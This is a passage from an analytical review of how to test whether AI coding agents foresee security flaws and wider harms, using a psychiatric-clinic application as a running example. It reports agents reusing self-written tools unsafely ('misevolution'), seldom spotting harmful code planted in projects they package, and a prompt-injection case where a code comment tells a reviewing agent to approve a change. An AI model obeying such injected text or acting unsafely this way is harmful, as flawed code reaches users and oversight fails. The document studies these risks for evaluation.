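Copies of one model can also find different flaws if they search in different ways. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. In one arrangement, agents worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look. The independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities and the coordinated agents found 266, with only 12 in common.

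Coordination doesn't explain all of that difference. The coordinated agents processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of their findings were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Inside those directories, the two arrangements cost about the same per vulnerability.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities both groups missed. The coordinated agents found 12 of the independent agents' 21 vulnerabilities, or 57%. They found about 133 in the assigned directories, so if that was also 57% of what was there, the total is about 230. The two groups together found about 140, so they missed about 90. The number missed is probably higher, because both groups were more likely to find the easy flaws.

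Copies of a model with the same instructions tend to behave alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a project the same name. Giving each reviewer a different part of the application or a different question should therefore help more than adding identical reviewers.

### Four auditors and 200 applications

Deng and colleagues audited 200 live vibe-coded applications with two agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex. Each agent audited every application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. Producing the four reports took about 14 million tokens and 39 minutes of computing time per application.

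| Stage | Left after this stage |
|---|---|
| Four auditors report possible vulnerabilities | 11,150 |
| Researchers and agents merge duplicates and drop flaws that AI didn't introduce | 2,125 |
| An agent traces each flaw and tries a harmless attack on the live site | 1,287 |
| Two researchers check each remaining flaw | 1,186 |

Most of the first reduction probably came from merging duplicates, so it tells us little about false alarms. The validation agent then rejected 39% of the candidates, and the researchers rejected 8% of what remained. An automated check can therefore save people most of the work of rejecting false alarms, although these counts don't show how many real flaws it also rejected.

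To estimate how much the auditors had missed, Deng and colleagues ran the pipeline on Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable web shop, and it found 95.7% of the known flaws. Juice Shop is a public application for teaching security, so the models had probably seen descriptions of many of its flaws in training, though some became public only afterwards.

Two security researchers also audited 20 of the real applications without seeing the pipeline's reports, and found nothing the pipeline had missed. Deng and colleagues conclude that the miss rate is below 15%, based on the "rule of three". If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, and 3/20 is 15%.

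Each trial here is one application, so the result puts an upper limit of 15% on how often an application has a flaw that the pipeline misses and a human auditor notices. It doesn't limit the share of flaws that the pipeline misses, and it excludes flaws that the auditors missed too. If auditors would notice an overlooked flaw only 36% of the time, the average recall of Scandariato and colleagues' student teams, the pipeline could have missed something in up to 42% of applications (15% / 0.36). Professional auditors may well do better than students, but they may also miss some of the same flaws as the models.

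### How security-review agents work

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe security-review agents that start with a threat model. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page, its agent reads a code repository and lists the entry points for attackers, trust boundaries, sensitive data and important code. Users can correct this threat model. The agent then looks for vulnerabilities and tries to reproduce them in an isolated environment. It proposes fixes for people to review but doesn't change the code itself.

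For the clinic, the process might go like this:

1. The threat model states that each patient may read only their own letters.
2. The agent sees that the letter page fetches a letter by its number alone.
3. In a test copy, it creates two patients, logs in as one and requests the other's letter.
4. The letter opens, so the agent reports the flaw, attaches the request as proof and proposes an ownership check.

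A mistake in the first step can undermine the others. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) says that false alarms most often arise because the model doesn't understand what a system trusts. It suggests writing down what the system trusts, and says that a statement such as "we trust authenticated clients" can remove a whole class of critical findings. At the clinic, that statement would remove the ownership flaw from the findings, because the attacker is a logged-in patient.

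The guide therefore recommends that the model draft the threat model, then interview someone who knows the system. One security chief told Anthropic that the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us".

Anthropic also advises using separate agents to find flaws and to verify them, because agents that did both jobs discarded real vulnerabilities. The verifier starts in a fresh environment and sees only the code and the reported flaw or a demonstration of it. Its instructions are to assume that the report is wrong and look for reasons. Among the teams Anthropic worked with, this approach roughly halved the rate of findings that nobody could exploit. Requiring the verifier to build a working attack brought the rate close to zero. But a failed attack doesn't prove that a finding is false, so a team that applied this requirement strictly could discard real flaws.

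Cloudflare recommends using a different model for verification. This could catch more false alarms, but a verifier only removes entries from the first model's list of flaws. If that list omits the possibility that patients might change the letter number, the verifier won't check it. The second model has to do its own search to find flaws the first one missed.

Anthropic's guide recommends dividing the code among agents and repeating the scan. It also warns that long checklists lead to fewer novel findings. But checklists such as STRIDE's threat trees help reviewers remember known attacks, so it may be best to run one search with a checklist and another without.

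The companies report more about false alarms than about missed flaws. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positive rates fell by more than half during testing, but doesn't give the starting rates. In 30 days, the agent scanned 1.2 million code changes and identified 792 critical flaws, but nobody knows how many it missed. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the models that do this work, and Anthropic's figures come from its partners' experience rather than a controlled experiment.

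Finding flaws has also become easier than getting them fixed. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of fixes for 97 of them, about 6%.

### Whether agents can replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most code review. He says they can find defects, enforce a consistent style and explain changes to the team faster and more cheaply than people. He considers human review of agents' code a dead end, because people approve long, plausible changes without really checking them, and the queue of unreviewed code grows as agents write faster.

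Some evidence supports his doubts about human review. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and observed them using an AI coding tool. None included security requirements in their first request, even when they had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. They also trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code. The sample was small and the tasks were short exercises, but knowing about security wasn't enough to make these developers ask for it.

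The case that agents are good enough to take over review is weaker. Monperrus ran no experiment and relies partly on agents' high scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix problems people have already reported. The models in Patel and colleagues' experiment could fix most defects described to them but rarely avoided them unprompted. High SWE-bench scores are therefore weak evidence that a reviewing agent would notice a flaw nobody has reported.

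Monperrus responds to the objection that an agent may approve a flawed change where an unsure person would ask a question. He proposes requiring several agents to all approve each change, and training them to admit uncertainty. Unanimous approval catches flaws well, but it helps less when the agents share blind spots, and a false alarm from any of them delays the release. He accepts that shared blind spots are a risk when one model family both writes and reviews the code, and suggests using specialised security models for the review.

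He has no full answer to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to an agent in the material it reads. For example, the attacker could add a code comment instructing the reviewing agent to approve the change. A human reviewer might overlook the comment but would be unlikely to obey it.

Critics also say people are needed to judge whether a change suits the system's long-term design, treats users fairly and respects their privacy. Monperrus replies that reviewers of individual changes seldom do this. He would leave design to separate architecture reviews, and ethics to the planning stage and to monitoring after release. That is reasonable for a large company, but a clinic manager who asks an agent for an application probably has none of these. If nobody reviews the code either, no person may ever consider whether receptionists should be able to read psychiatric letters.

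Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of design and regulated code, and would have a person step in when an agent reports uncertainty. Uncertainty reports can't help with a harm the agent hasn't foreseen, because the agent has no uncertainty about it to report. A fixed rule would be safer, such as requiring a person to review any change that affects access to patients' letters.

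### Reading the model's analysis first

A person who reviews an agent's work may consider fewer hazards after seeing the agent's own analysis. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes this narrowing, the "competence shadow", in safety engineering. In the paper's example, a model analyses a robot that cares for elderly people at home and lists mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer who starts from that list may check it carefully but never ask how someone with dementia would react to the robot.

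Siddique proposes four causes and gives each a number for how much of the engineer's ability to find further hazards remains:

| Cause | Effect on the engineer | Assumed share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Thinks mainly of hazards like those on the list | 80% |
| Attention | Spends most of the time checking the list | 30% |
| Confidence | Drops some hazards because the model didn't name them | 70% |
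| Time pressure | Has less time, because the model's draft was so quick | 60% |

He multiplies these and gets about 10% (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6). He also assumes that the engineer alone would find 85% of hazards and the model alone 65%. An engineer who reads the model's list first then finds only about 9% of the hazards the model missed (0.10 × 0.85), so together they find 68% (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09). That is 17 percentage points less than the engineer would find alone.

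Siddique says that these numbers are illustrative and calls for experiments to measure them. He does cite a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants weren't analysing hazards, though.

Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work. The last column below repeats his calculations but replaces his 85% and 65% with two measured values: the student teams' average recall of 36% and the 73% that Adamov and colleagues' GPT-5 tool achieved on the practice bank without extra documents.

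| Arrangement | How it works | Hazards found, his values | Person 36%, model 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | A person reviews the model's analysis | 68% | 74% |
| Independent | Three people and the model work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% | 83% |
| Model as assistant | People do the analysis, and the model handles formatting and cross-references | 84% | 35% |
| Person first | A person writes an analysis, then the model looks for gaps | 90% | 59% |

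The two measured values come from different systems, so the last column isn't a forecast. But it shows the ranking depends heavily on the assumption that people find more than the model does. With a weaker analyst, starting with the model beats starting with the person. This is partly because Siddique assumes people keep every correct finding when the model goes first, but accept only 70% of its correct suggestions when it goes second.

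The calculations also contain some errors. Siddique writes that starting with the model does no harm if the model alone finds at least 74% of hazards, but his formula puts that threshold at 84%. The comparison also favors the independent arrangement, which has three people while the others have one. With one person, its formula gives 84% of hazards found, less than the 85% that person finds alone, which is impossible when the model's findings only add to the list.

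The independent arrangement still does well in both columns, and a simple version of it would take the clinic little effort. Before anyone sees the agent's threat list, the manager could ask a nurse and a receptionist to write down what might go wrong with the application. A receptionist who has just read about how outsiders could steal letters may not think to mention that phone calls often interrupt staff while they are opening one.

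## Harms that are not security flaws

An application can have no vulnerabilities, work exactly as its designers intended, and still harm people. Tools built on language models help people name more of these harms. But the main studies of such tools measured how many harms people named or how plausible the harms seemed, not whether the harms later happened.

*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reprints the checklist for authors from the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Under the checklist, authors should consider harm from the intended use of a technology, both when it works correctly and when it gives wrong results, and harm from misuse. Security reviews look mainly for misuse, so they can miss harm from an application that works correctly.

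### Four harms the clinic application could cause

Suppose the clinic's agent has fixed every flaw described so far. Patients can open only their own letters, and no referral gets lost.

Legitimate use can still compromise patients' privacy. When a letter arrives, the application emails the patient to confirm that the psychiatry team has received it. The email goes to the right address, but the patient's partner reads it on the family tablet.

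An authorised user can misuse the application. For example, a receptionist might open letters about her former husband's new partner out of curiosity. Staff may open any letter, so every access check passes. The agent could limit receptionists to the letters they need that week, but that might slow them down in an emergency.

The application can also harm people who never use it. The nurse books appointments in the order that letters reach the staff list. Patients without smartphones still bring in paper letters, which a receptionist scans on Fridays, so these patients now wait longer than everyone else. The clinic's own figures may still show a shorter average wait.

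Some harms appear only when an application handles more work or is used in a new setting. A list with the newest letters at the top works well for a clinic that receives ten letters a day. After the clinic merges with four others and receives 300 a day, older letters end up too far down the list to be noticed. The application also lets staff read every letter. If the clinic lends it to a company's occupational health service, those staff work for the patients' employer.

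The agent can find the email's wording and the access rules in the code it wrote, but it would have to ask to find out that the clinic still accepts paper letters or plans to merge.

### Methods for finding these harms

LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven, does for privacy roughly what STRIDE does for security. The analyst draws the same kind of data flow diagram and checks its elements against seven categories, whose initials give the method its name:

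| Category | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Linking | A patient's letters together suggest she is having fertility treatment, though no single letter mentions it |
| Identifying | A monthly report leaves out names but gives ages, postcodes and conditions, so a reader recognises a neighbour |
| Non-repudiation | The upload record proves that a patient sought help for addiction, and a former spouse's lawyer asks for it |
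| Detecting | A text message on a locked phone reveals that its owner is a patient |
| Data disclosure | The application stores whole letters when staff need only one page |
| Unawareness | Patients don't know that receptionists can read their letters |
| Non-compliance | The clinic keeps letters for longer than the law allows |

Non-repudiation shows how privacy and security can conflict. In STRIDE, a missing record is a threat because a doctor could deny having opened a letter, while in LINDDUN, a record that a patient can't deny may be the threat. The clinic might keep its log of what staff open but delete a patient's upload history once someone has dealt with the letter.

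LINDDUN covers only privacy, so it would probably not lead an analyst to the patients with paper letters. A stakeholder list might, because it includes everyone the application affects, even people who never use it. An ethical matrix turns this list into a table, with stakeholders as rows and ethical principles or types of error as columns, and the analyst checks each cell for concerns. *ECHO* (2025) combines the matrix with vignettes, short invented scenes that help people picture how a harm would happen.

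Longer scenarios help with harms that take several steps to develop. In the Futures Wheel method, a group writes a development in the middle of a page and repeatedly asks what would happen next. For the clinic, reception might stop accepting paper once most patients upload their letters. Older patients might then ask relatives to upload for them, and the relatives would read letters that the patients would have kept private. Models can also write such scenarios. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), models wrote the stories and people decided which outcomes were harms.

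Impact assessments put similar questions into a form that an organisation completes before release. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes their purpose as making harms visible, establishing who is accountable for them, and ensuring that someone takes practical steps. There are many templates, including one from Microsoft, but little evidence on how well they work. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a class of 38 students worked in teams, and each team completed one of three prominent forms for an imagined video chatbot. The students reported similar problems with all three forms, including doubts about whether they help people foresee harm. The study collected these opinions through questionnaires and did not measure how many harms the teams missed.

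### What researchers mention about their own work

Researchers' impact statements are some of the best evidence on how people assess their own work. In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to discuss the positive and negative effects the research could have on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected all 1,898 statements. They averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, for instance by writing "not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theoretical papers and 2% for applied ones.

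Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety came up often. The statements also used more words related to "positive" (4.6 on average) than to "negative" (3.6). This measure is crude, since "no negative effects" adds to the negative count, but it fits with what Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) found when they read 300 of the statements more closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors described only benefits. Others wrote that the effects were difficult to discuss because they would depend on how people applied the work, which an agent could also say of almost anything it builds.

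NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reviewed three groups of papers, including those from a 2024 conference that offered an optional extra page for ethics. Of that conference's 133 papers, 37 used the page, and 29 of those discussed possible ethical implications. Thirteen of the 29 mentioned copyright infringement, eight mentioned lost jobs, and only three each mentioned privacy and the climate.

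The second group was 25 prominent papers on music generation, most of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement, and only two of those discussed copyright infringement. None of the 25 mentioned the environment. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of acknowledging copyright problems. If so, some omissions may not be failures of foresight, because the authors thought of the harm and left it out.

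The third venue, a conference on musical interfaces, required ethics statements. Of its 50 AI-related papers, 49 included one, but many covered little beyond the items in the conference's instructions, such as funding and consent. A harness that makes an agent fill in a "possible harms" box would probably get similar results.

### Model-supported tools

AHA!, an early tool, uses a model to help fill in an ethical matrix. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) tested it on five imagined AI systems, including one that diagnosed diseases. GPT-3 drafted most of the stakeholder lists. For each combination of stakeholder and error, the software then wrote an unfinished vignette, such as "you may be harmed because...". GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers completed the vignettes, producing 4,113 answers.

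The researchers judged only 7% of the answers not meaningful, because they either made no sense or described no harm. For the diagnosis system, the crowd's answers covered an average of 8.2 types of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3's covered 7.7, and the two sets together covered 11.0. The crowd and GPT-3 do seem to produce different types of harm, but the combined set also had about twice as many answers, which by itself would raise the number of types. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed, but they also warned that the tool could replace the work of imagining harms with a demanding job of reviewing them.

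*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for people who build AI features by writing prompts. It shows them news reports of related incidents and suggests uses, stakeholders and harms, which they can edit. 42 people at Google listed harms from an email summariser, practised on another feature with one of three aids, and then listed harms from an article summariser without help. Those who had practised with Farsight named 2.4 more harms than before, and those who had used a simpler version named 3.0 more. Those who had used a written guide based on existing methods named almost the same number as before.

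Practice with the tool also changed how people approached the task. Before, most people started by thinking about how the feature could fail. Afterwards, more people started with who would use it and for what, and more considered people who don't use the feature at all.

The rated likelihood and severity of the harms didn't change significantly, but the raters barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. A real improvement or decline could easily have been missed.

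A more recent study suggests that a model's help is less useful for specialised systems. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people, half of them with a tool based on GPT-4.1. Participants discussed a chatbot companion in six workshops and a system for allocating donated kidneys in the other four.

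| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: risks named | 96 | 80 |
| Chatbot: plausibility (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 |
| Kidney system: risks named | 46 | 42 |
| Kidney system: plausibility (1–5) | 3.70 | 3.65 |

The risks for the chatbot were more numerous and more plausible. For the kidney system, the differences in number and plausibility were small and could easily be due to the particular groups, since there were only two workshops on each side. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, so they may not have been able to tell a well-founded medical risk from one that only sounded right.

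The researchers also noticed that people's own ideas were more often about long-term effects and whole systems, while the model's were mostly about what the AI could or couldn't do. An agent assessing the clinic application without human help might therefore be better at spotting a badly read scan than at foreseeing what happens once reception stops taking paper. One participant said the group became less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short.

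*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that searches 2,034 past AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product, by comparing features such as the technology, the users and the setting. For a digital wallet, the tool found that a chatbot service had exposed users' private conversations to other users. A search that compared only the wording of descriptions found a dispute over training images.

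GPT-4o preferred the tool's choice to the simpler search's in 86.2% of 246 comparisons, and in 85.3% of 150 comparisons using products from a later period. But GPT-4o also produced the relevance scores used to train the tool, so the tool may have partly learned GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers compared 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is somewhat reassuring. In a separate test, 21 people rated their own risk assessment plans more highly after using RiskLens, but the test had no comparison group, and people often feel better about a second draft.

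The four studies measured different things:

| Tool | Number of harms | Plausibility or relevance | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA! | Yes, and their variety | Only whether each answer was meaningful | No |
| Farsight | Yes | Rated likelihood and severity | No |
| Govers and colleagues' tool | Yes | Rated plausibility, probability and severity | No |
| RiskLens | No | Relevance of past incidents | No |

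Nobody checked whether the later products in the RiskLens test went on to cause similar harm, so they don't fill the last column. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, which trained models on news coverage of AI's negative effects, also relied on qualities such as coherence and plausibility to evaluate their output.

With all of these tools, people describe the product and use the tool's suggestions to assess it. An agent assessing an application it had just built would have to write the description itself and decide which suggestions to take seriously, and these studies didn't test that.

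### Tools that agents make or adopt for themselves

Some agents save tools they have written or found so they can reuse them. A tool that was harmless in its first task can cause harm in a later one. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to undesirable or harmful results.

In one example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records. The tool worked as written but left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. This could happen at the clinic if the agent reused a mailing-list tool to prepare letters for researchers.

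Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but had a security risk. On average, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In about half of these cases the tool was flawed, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Reviewing a tool only when the agent first saves it would miss the second kind of failure. The researchers recommend checking the tool again each time the agent reuses it, though they didn't test this.

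Another experiment tested whether agents notice harmful code in a project they are adopting. The researchers hid such code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to package each one as a tool. The best of six models refused 7.3% of the time, and two refused 0.3%. When the researchers told agents to assess the project's safety first, the best model's refusal rate rose to 69.0%, and another model's rose from 2.7% to 68.5%.

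So these agents could often recognise the danger but rarely looked for it unprompted, much like the coding agents that wrote safer applications when told to make them "ready for production". Refusal rates alone don't show whether the warned agents also refused harmless projects. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of 683 papers, concludes that material that was harmless when saved can become unsafe if an agent keeps it longer, trusts it more or uses it more widely than was originally appropriate. The survey also found little research on repairing the consequences. If the clinic's agent corrects its tool for removing personal details, the files it has already sent to researchers still contain the ages and postcodes, and any new tools it copied from the old one might still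 fail to remove them.

### Why recall is harder to define

Tests can often show whether a vulnerability belongs on the reference list, but they cannot show whether letting receptionists read psychiatric letters is a harm.

The score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the harms. Suppose the reference list for the clinic has ten harms and an agent names six of them, including longer waits for people without smartphones, so recall is 60%. Another evaluator splits that entry into separate harms to older, poorer and homeless patients, so the list now has 12. If the agent's general statement counts for all three, recall is 67% (8 of 12). If it counts for none, because it names no group, recall is 42% (5 of 12). Buçinca and colleagues counted the same type of harm separately for each stakeholder, since damage to one doctor's reputation is very different from damage to the whole profession's.

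Harms also lead to further harms, so a list of them could continue indefinitely. A late appointment may lead a patient to lose a job, and then a home. Evaluators have to end their list at some point, and an agent that foresees harms beyond that point gets no credit for them.

People also disagree about which people and effects to count. Farsight suggested that students who don't use a maths tutoring app might feel left behind. Some participants considered this an important effect, while others argued that a feature can't harm people who don't use it. An evaluator who agreed with the second group would leave the clinic's patients who use paper off the list. People disagree about the baseline too. If the application shortens the average wait but lengthens it for some patients, one person will see a harm and another an unevenly distributed improvement.

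Experience matters too. One harm in the Farsight study was that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. Three raters scored its likelihood 1, 4 and 3 out of 4, perhaps because some knew more than others about how journalists use such tools. Govers and colleagues, by contrast, report substantial agreement among their raters, but they used a different statistic, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

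Written rules can help people count harms more consistently, but someone who disagrees with the rules will still disagree with the resulting list. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares companies' disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents, has a rulebook for deciding what is an AI harm. The rulebook includes harm to the company itself but excludes a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about a company's AI, because that harm comes from the claims rather than the AI.

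Farsight suggests recruiting raters from the groups that an application could affect. For the clinic, these would include receptionists and patients who bring in paper letters. An evaluator could then collect a list of harms from each group and report recall for each list. An agent might name nine of the ten harms on the manager's list but only two of the ten on the patients' list, and an overall recall of 55% would hide that gap.

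## How to test whether an agent foresees harm

An evaluator tests whether an agent foresees harm by comparing the agent's predictions with a reference list of harms that could happen. Nobody has a complete list for any real application, and an agent can score well on some lists without foreseeing anything. A good test therefore combines several kinds of list and estimates how many harms are missing from all of them.

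### What to score predictions against

Evaluators have five main options:

| Reference list | What it misses | How an agent could score well without foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that experts list | Anything the experts didn't think of | Recite common threats |
| Flaws planted in the artifact | Mistakes the agent would make itself | Learn what planted flaws look like |
| Flaws later fixed in real projects | Flaws that nobody has noticed | Remember the fix from training |
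| Successful attacks on the artifact | Harms without an attacker, and attacks nobody tried | Block only the attacks that testers usually try |
| Incidents after release | Harms that nobody reports, or that take years to appear | Build something that keeps no logs |

If the list of known harms is incomplete, a correct prediction can count as a false alarm. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) examines 50 top-ranked findings from a tool that searches code for vulnerabilities. Only 23 matched known vulnerabilities, a precision of 46%, but 14 of the other 27 were also real, which raises precision to 74%. Evaluators should therefore check unmatched predictions before calling them wrong.

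Evaluators who plant a flaw know what they changed, but they may not know every problem the change can cause. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers tampered with records of a financial agent's actions and had models look for the broken rules. They found that one tampered record could break more than one rule, so their answer key was incomplete. In the next version of the test, they kept a task only if separately written checks of the rules matched the key exactly.

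The number of flaws in each artifact also affects the score. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C files that had one flaw each, but only 39% in files that had nine. The models in that study are old, but the result suggests that a test with a single planted flaw can overstate the share of flaws an agent would find in an application with many.

Tests may also leave out whole categories of threat. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks on language models into a 24-cell grid based on STRIDE and found that three leading benchmarks covered at most six cells.

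Flaws that developers later fixed, which SusVibes uses, are more realistic because somebody really made those mistakes. However, an agent can avoid the old flaw and add a new one. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, some of the new vulnerabilities were in configuration files and build scripts that agents had added, so no list of old flaws could have included them.

A successful attack proves that a flaw is real, but code can withstand one attack and still be flawed. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents that repair vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Earlier tests had counted a repair as successful if it stopped one known attack, and the top three agents passed that test more than 97% of the time. Their success rate fell to between 75% and 82% when repairs had to stop several related attacks, and to roughly half when the program also had to keep behaving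 correctly. Agents often added a check where the program crashed and left the original mistake in place. In the clinic example, a repair like this would block requests for letter 1042 but leave the other letters open.

Incidents are the closest of the five to what people care about, and they include lost referrals as well as leaks. But they are slow to appear and depend on luck. Attackers may never notice a small clinic, and a receptionist who reads a neighbour's letter won't report it. Incidents that become public also tend to be unusual. Deng and colleagues mention an official vulnerability record about Lovable, a platform that builds applications with AI. That record covers many sites whose weak database rules let strangers read users' data, whereas a leak from one clinic might never get a record.

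### Whether safety analysis has a right answer

Siddique argues that nobody can benchmark safety analysis in the way that people benchmark programming. Code either compiles or it doesn't, and tests either pass or fail. He gives three reasons why safety analysis is different:

- The right answer depends on the setting. An unexpected arm movement by a robot is a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell, a serious one in a rehabilitation clinic, and a critical one in the home of somebody with dementia.
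- Nobody can confirm before release that an analysis is complete. Some failures appear only years later, and companies often keep their incident records private.
- Experts can reasonably disagree. Five engineers who analyse one system will draw five different fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident.

The first reason is a good argument for describing the setting, but testing is still possible. If a request explains that a clinic treats psychiatric patients and that phone calls often interrupt its receptionists, experts can judge how severe each harm would be there. The result might not apply to a clinic that treats sports injuries.

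Disagreement matters more for some harms than for others. Two fault trees can look different and still contain the same hazard. Evaluators can settle some disagreements by attempting an attack, such as trying to open one patient's letter while logged in as another. The two researchers who checked vulnerabilities for Deng and colleagues agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87. For harms they can't test this way, evaluators need separate lists from the people affected.

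Incompleteness is the hardest problem, and none of the five reference lists solves it. Evaluators therefore can't say that an agent found 90% of all possible harms, though they can show that it missed a leak that an attacker found within an hour. This makes tests better at showing that an agent is unreliable than at showing that it is reliable.

Siddique's formulas define quality as the share of a "complete set of safety-critical issues" that an analysis identifies, but he says nobody can know that set before release. He also calls for new benchmarks of what people and AI find together. So his argument is a better reason to interpret scores carefully than to stop scoring.

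He also makes software testing sound more reliable than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 programming tasks that a model had often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. One test required a function with a specific name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

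### Estimating the harms nobody found

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the number of harms that no reviewer found. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population.

Reviewers can take the place of the two catches. If one finds n₁ harms, the other finds n₂, and m of these are the same, then:

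estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two people review the clinic application separately and find 24 and 20 harms, with 12 in common. The second person found half of the first person's harms (12 of 24), so the second person's 20 harms are probably about half of all the harms. That makes the total about 40 (24 × 20 / 12). Together the two people found 32, so they missed about eight.

The estimate can be too low when the reviewers are similar, because they will share many findings even if they both miss a lot. Suppose two sessions of the same model list 24 and 20 harms, with 18 in common. They have found 26 between them, and the estimated total is about 27 (24 × 20 / 18), which suggests they missed only one. If the true total is still 40, they missed 14.

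The estimate will be too low if some harms are much easier to find than others, even when the reviewers have nothing in common. Say the application has 20 easy harms, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer finds about 20 harms, and about 16 of those are the same, so the formula gives a total of roughly 24 instead of 40.

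The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer writes "patients can open each other's letters" and the other writes "the server trusts the record number", an evaluator may not realise that both comments describe the same problem. If the evaluator recognises only eight of the 12 matches in the first example, the estimate rises to 60.

Researchers have used capture-recapture in software inspection since 1992 (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the method on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The versions usually underestimated the number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough to be useful, and with three,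 the best version's typical error was −27%. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the estimates were too low, and improved them with a correction based on experience. Less often, an estimate is wildly wrong. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, point out that users can't trust a method that is usually accurate but occasionally far off, because they don't know when it is off.

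Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, suggest using the formula more cautiously for AI agents. If agents tend to find the same things, the formula gives a minimum for the number missed, and therefore a maximum for recall. In their example, three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 scientific papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. These counts alone are consistent with any recall from 13% to 100%. The overlap between the reviewers implies that they missed at least 150 good papers, so recall is at most 44%. It could still be as low as 13%, because there may be good papers that no AI reviewer would pick.

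To learn more, somebody has to check what the agents left out, and Chang and Zhang recommend doing this with a random sample. For security threats, the sample could come from the pairs of component and STRIDE category in each application's diagram. The clinic has 37 such pairs. Suppose a set of applications has 1,000 pairs, and the reviewers named no threats for 800 of them. If an expert examines 100 of the 800 at random and finds real threats in four, the estimate is that about 32 of the 800 (4%) contain threats that everyone missed. Because the estimate rests on only four pairs with threats, the true number could be anywhere from about 9 to 79.

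A sample like this can't include harms that don't belong to any pair. One such harm is the referral that disappears from the staff list when a receptionist opens it, so taking more samples would never reveal it.

Agents' claims need checking even when many agents agree. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents endorsed a vulnerability that a single test showed didn't exist.

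### When agents remember the answer

Contamination means that a model's training data included a test's tasks or answers. It is a serious problem for tests based on old flaws, because the fixes are usually public.

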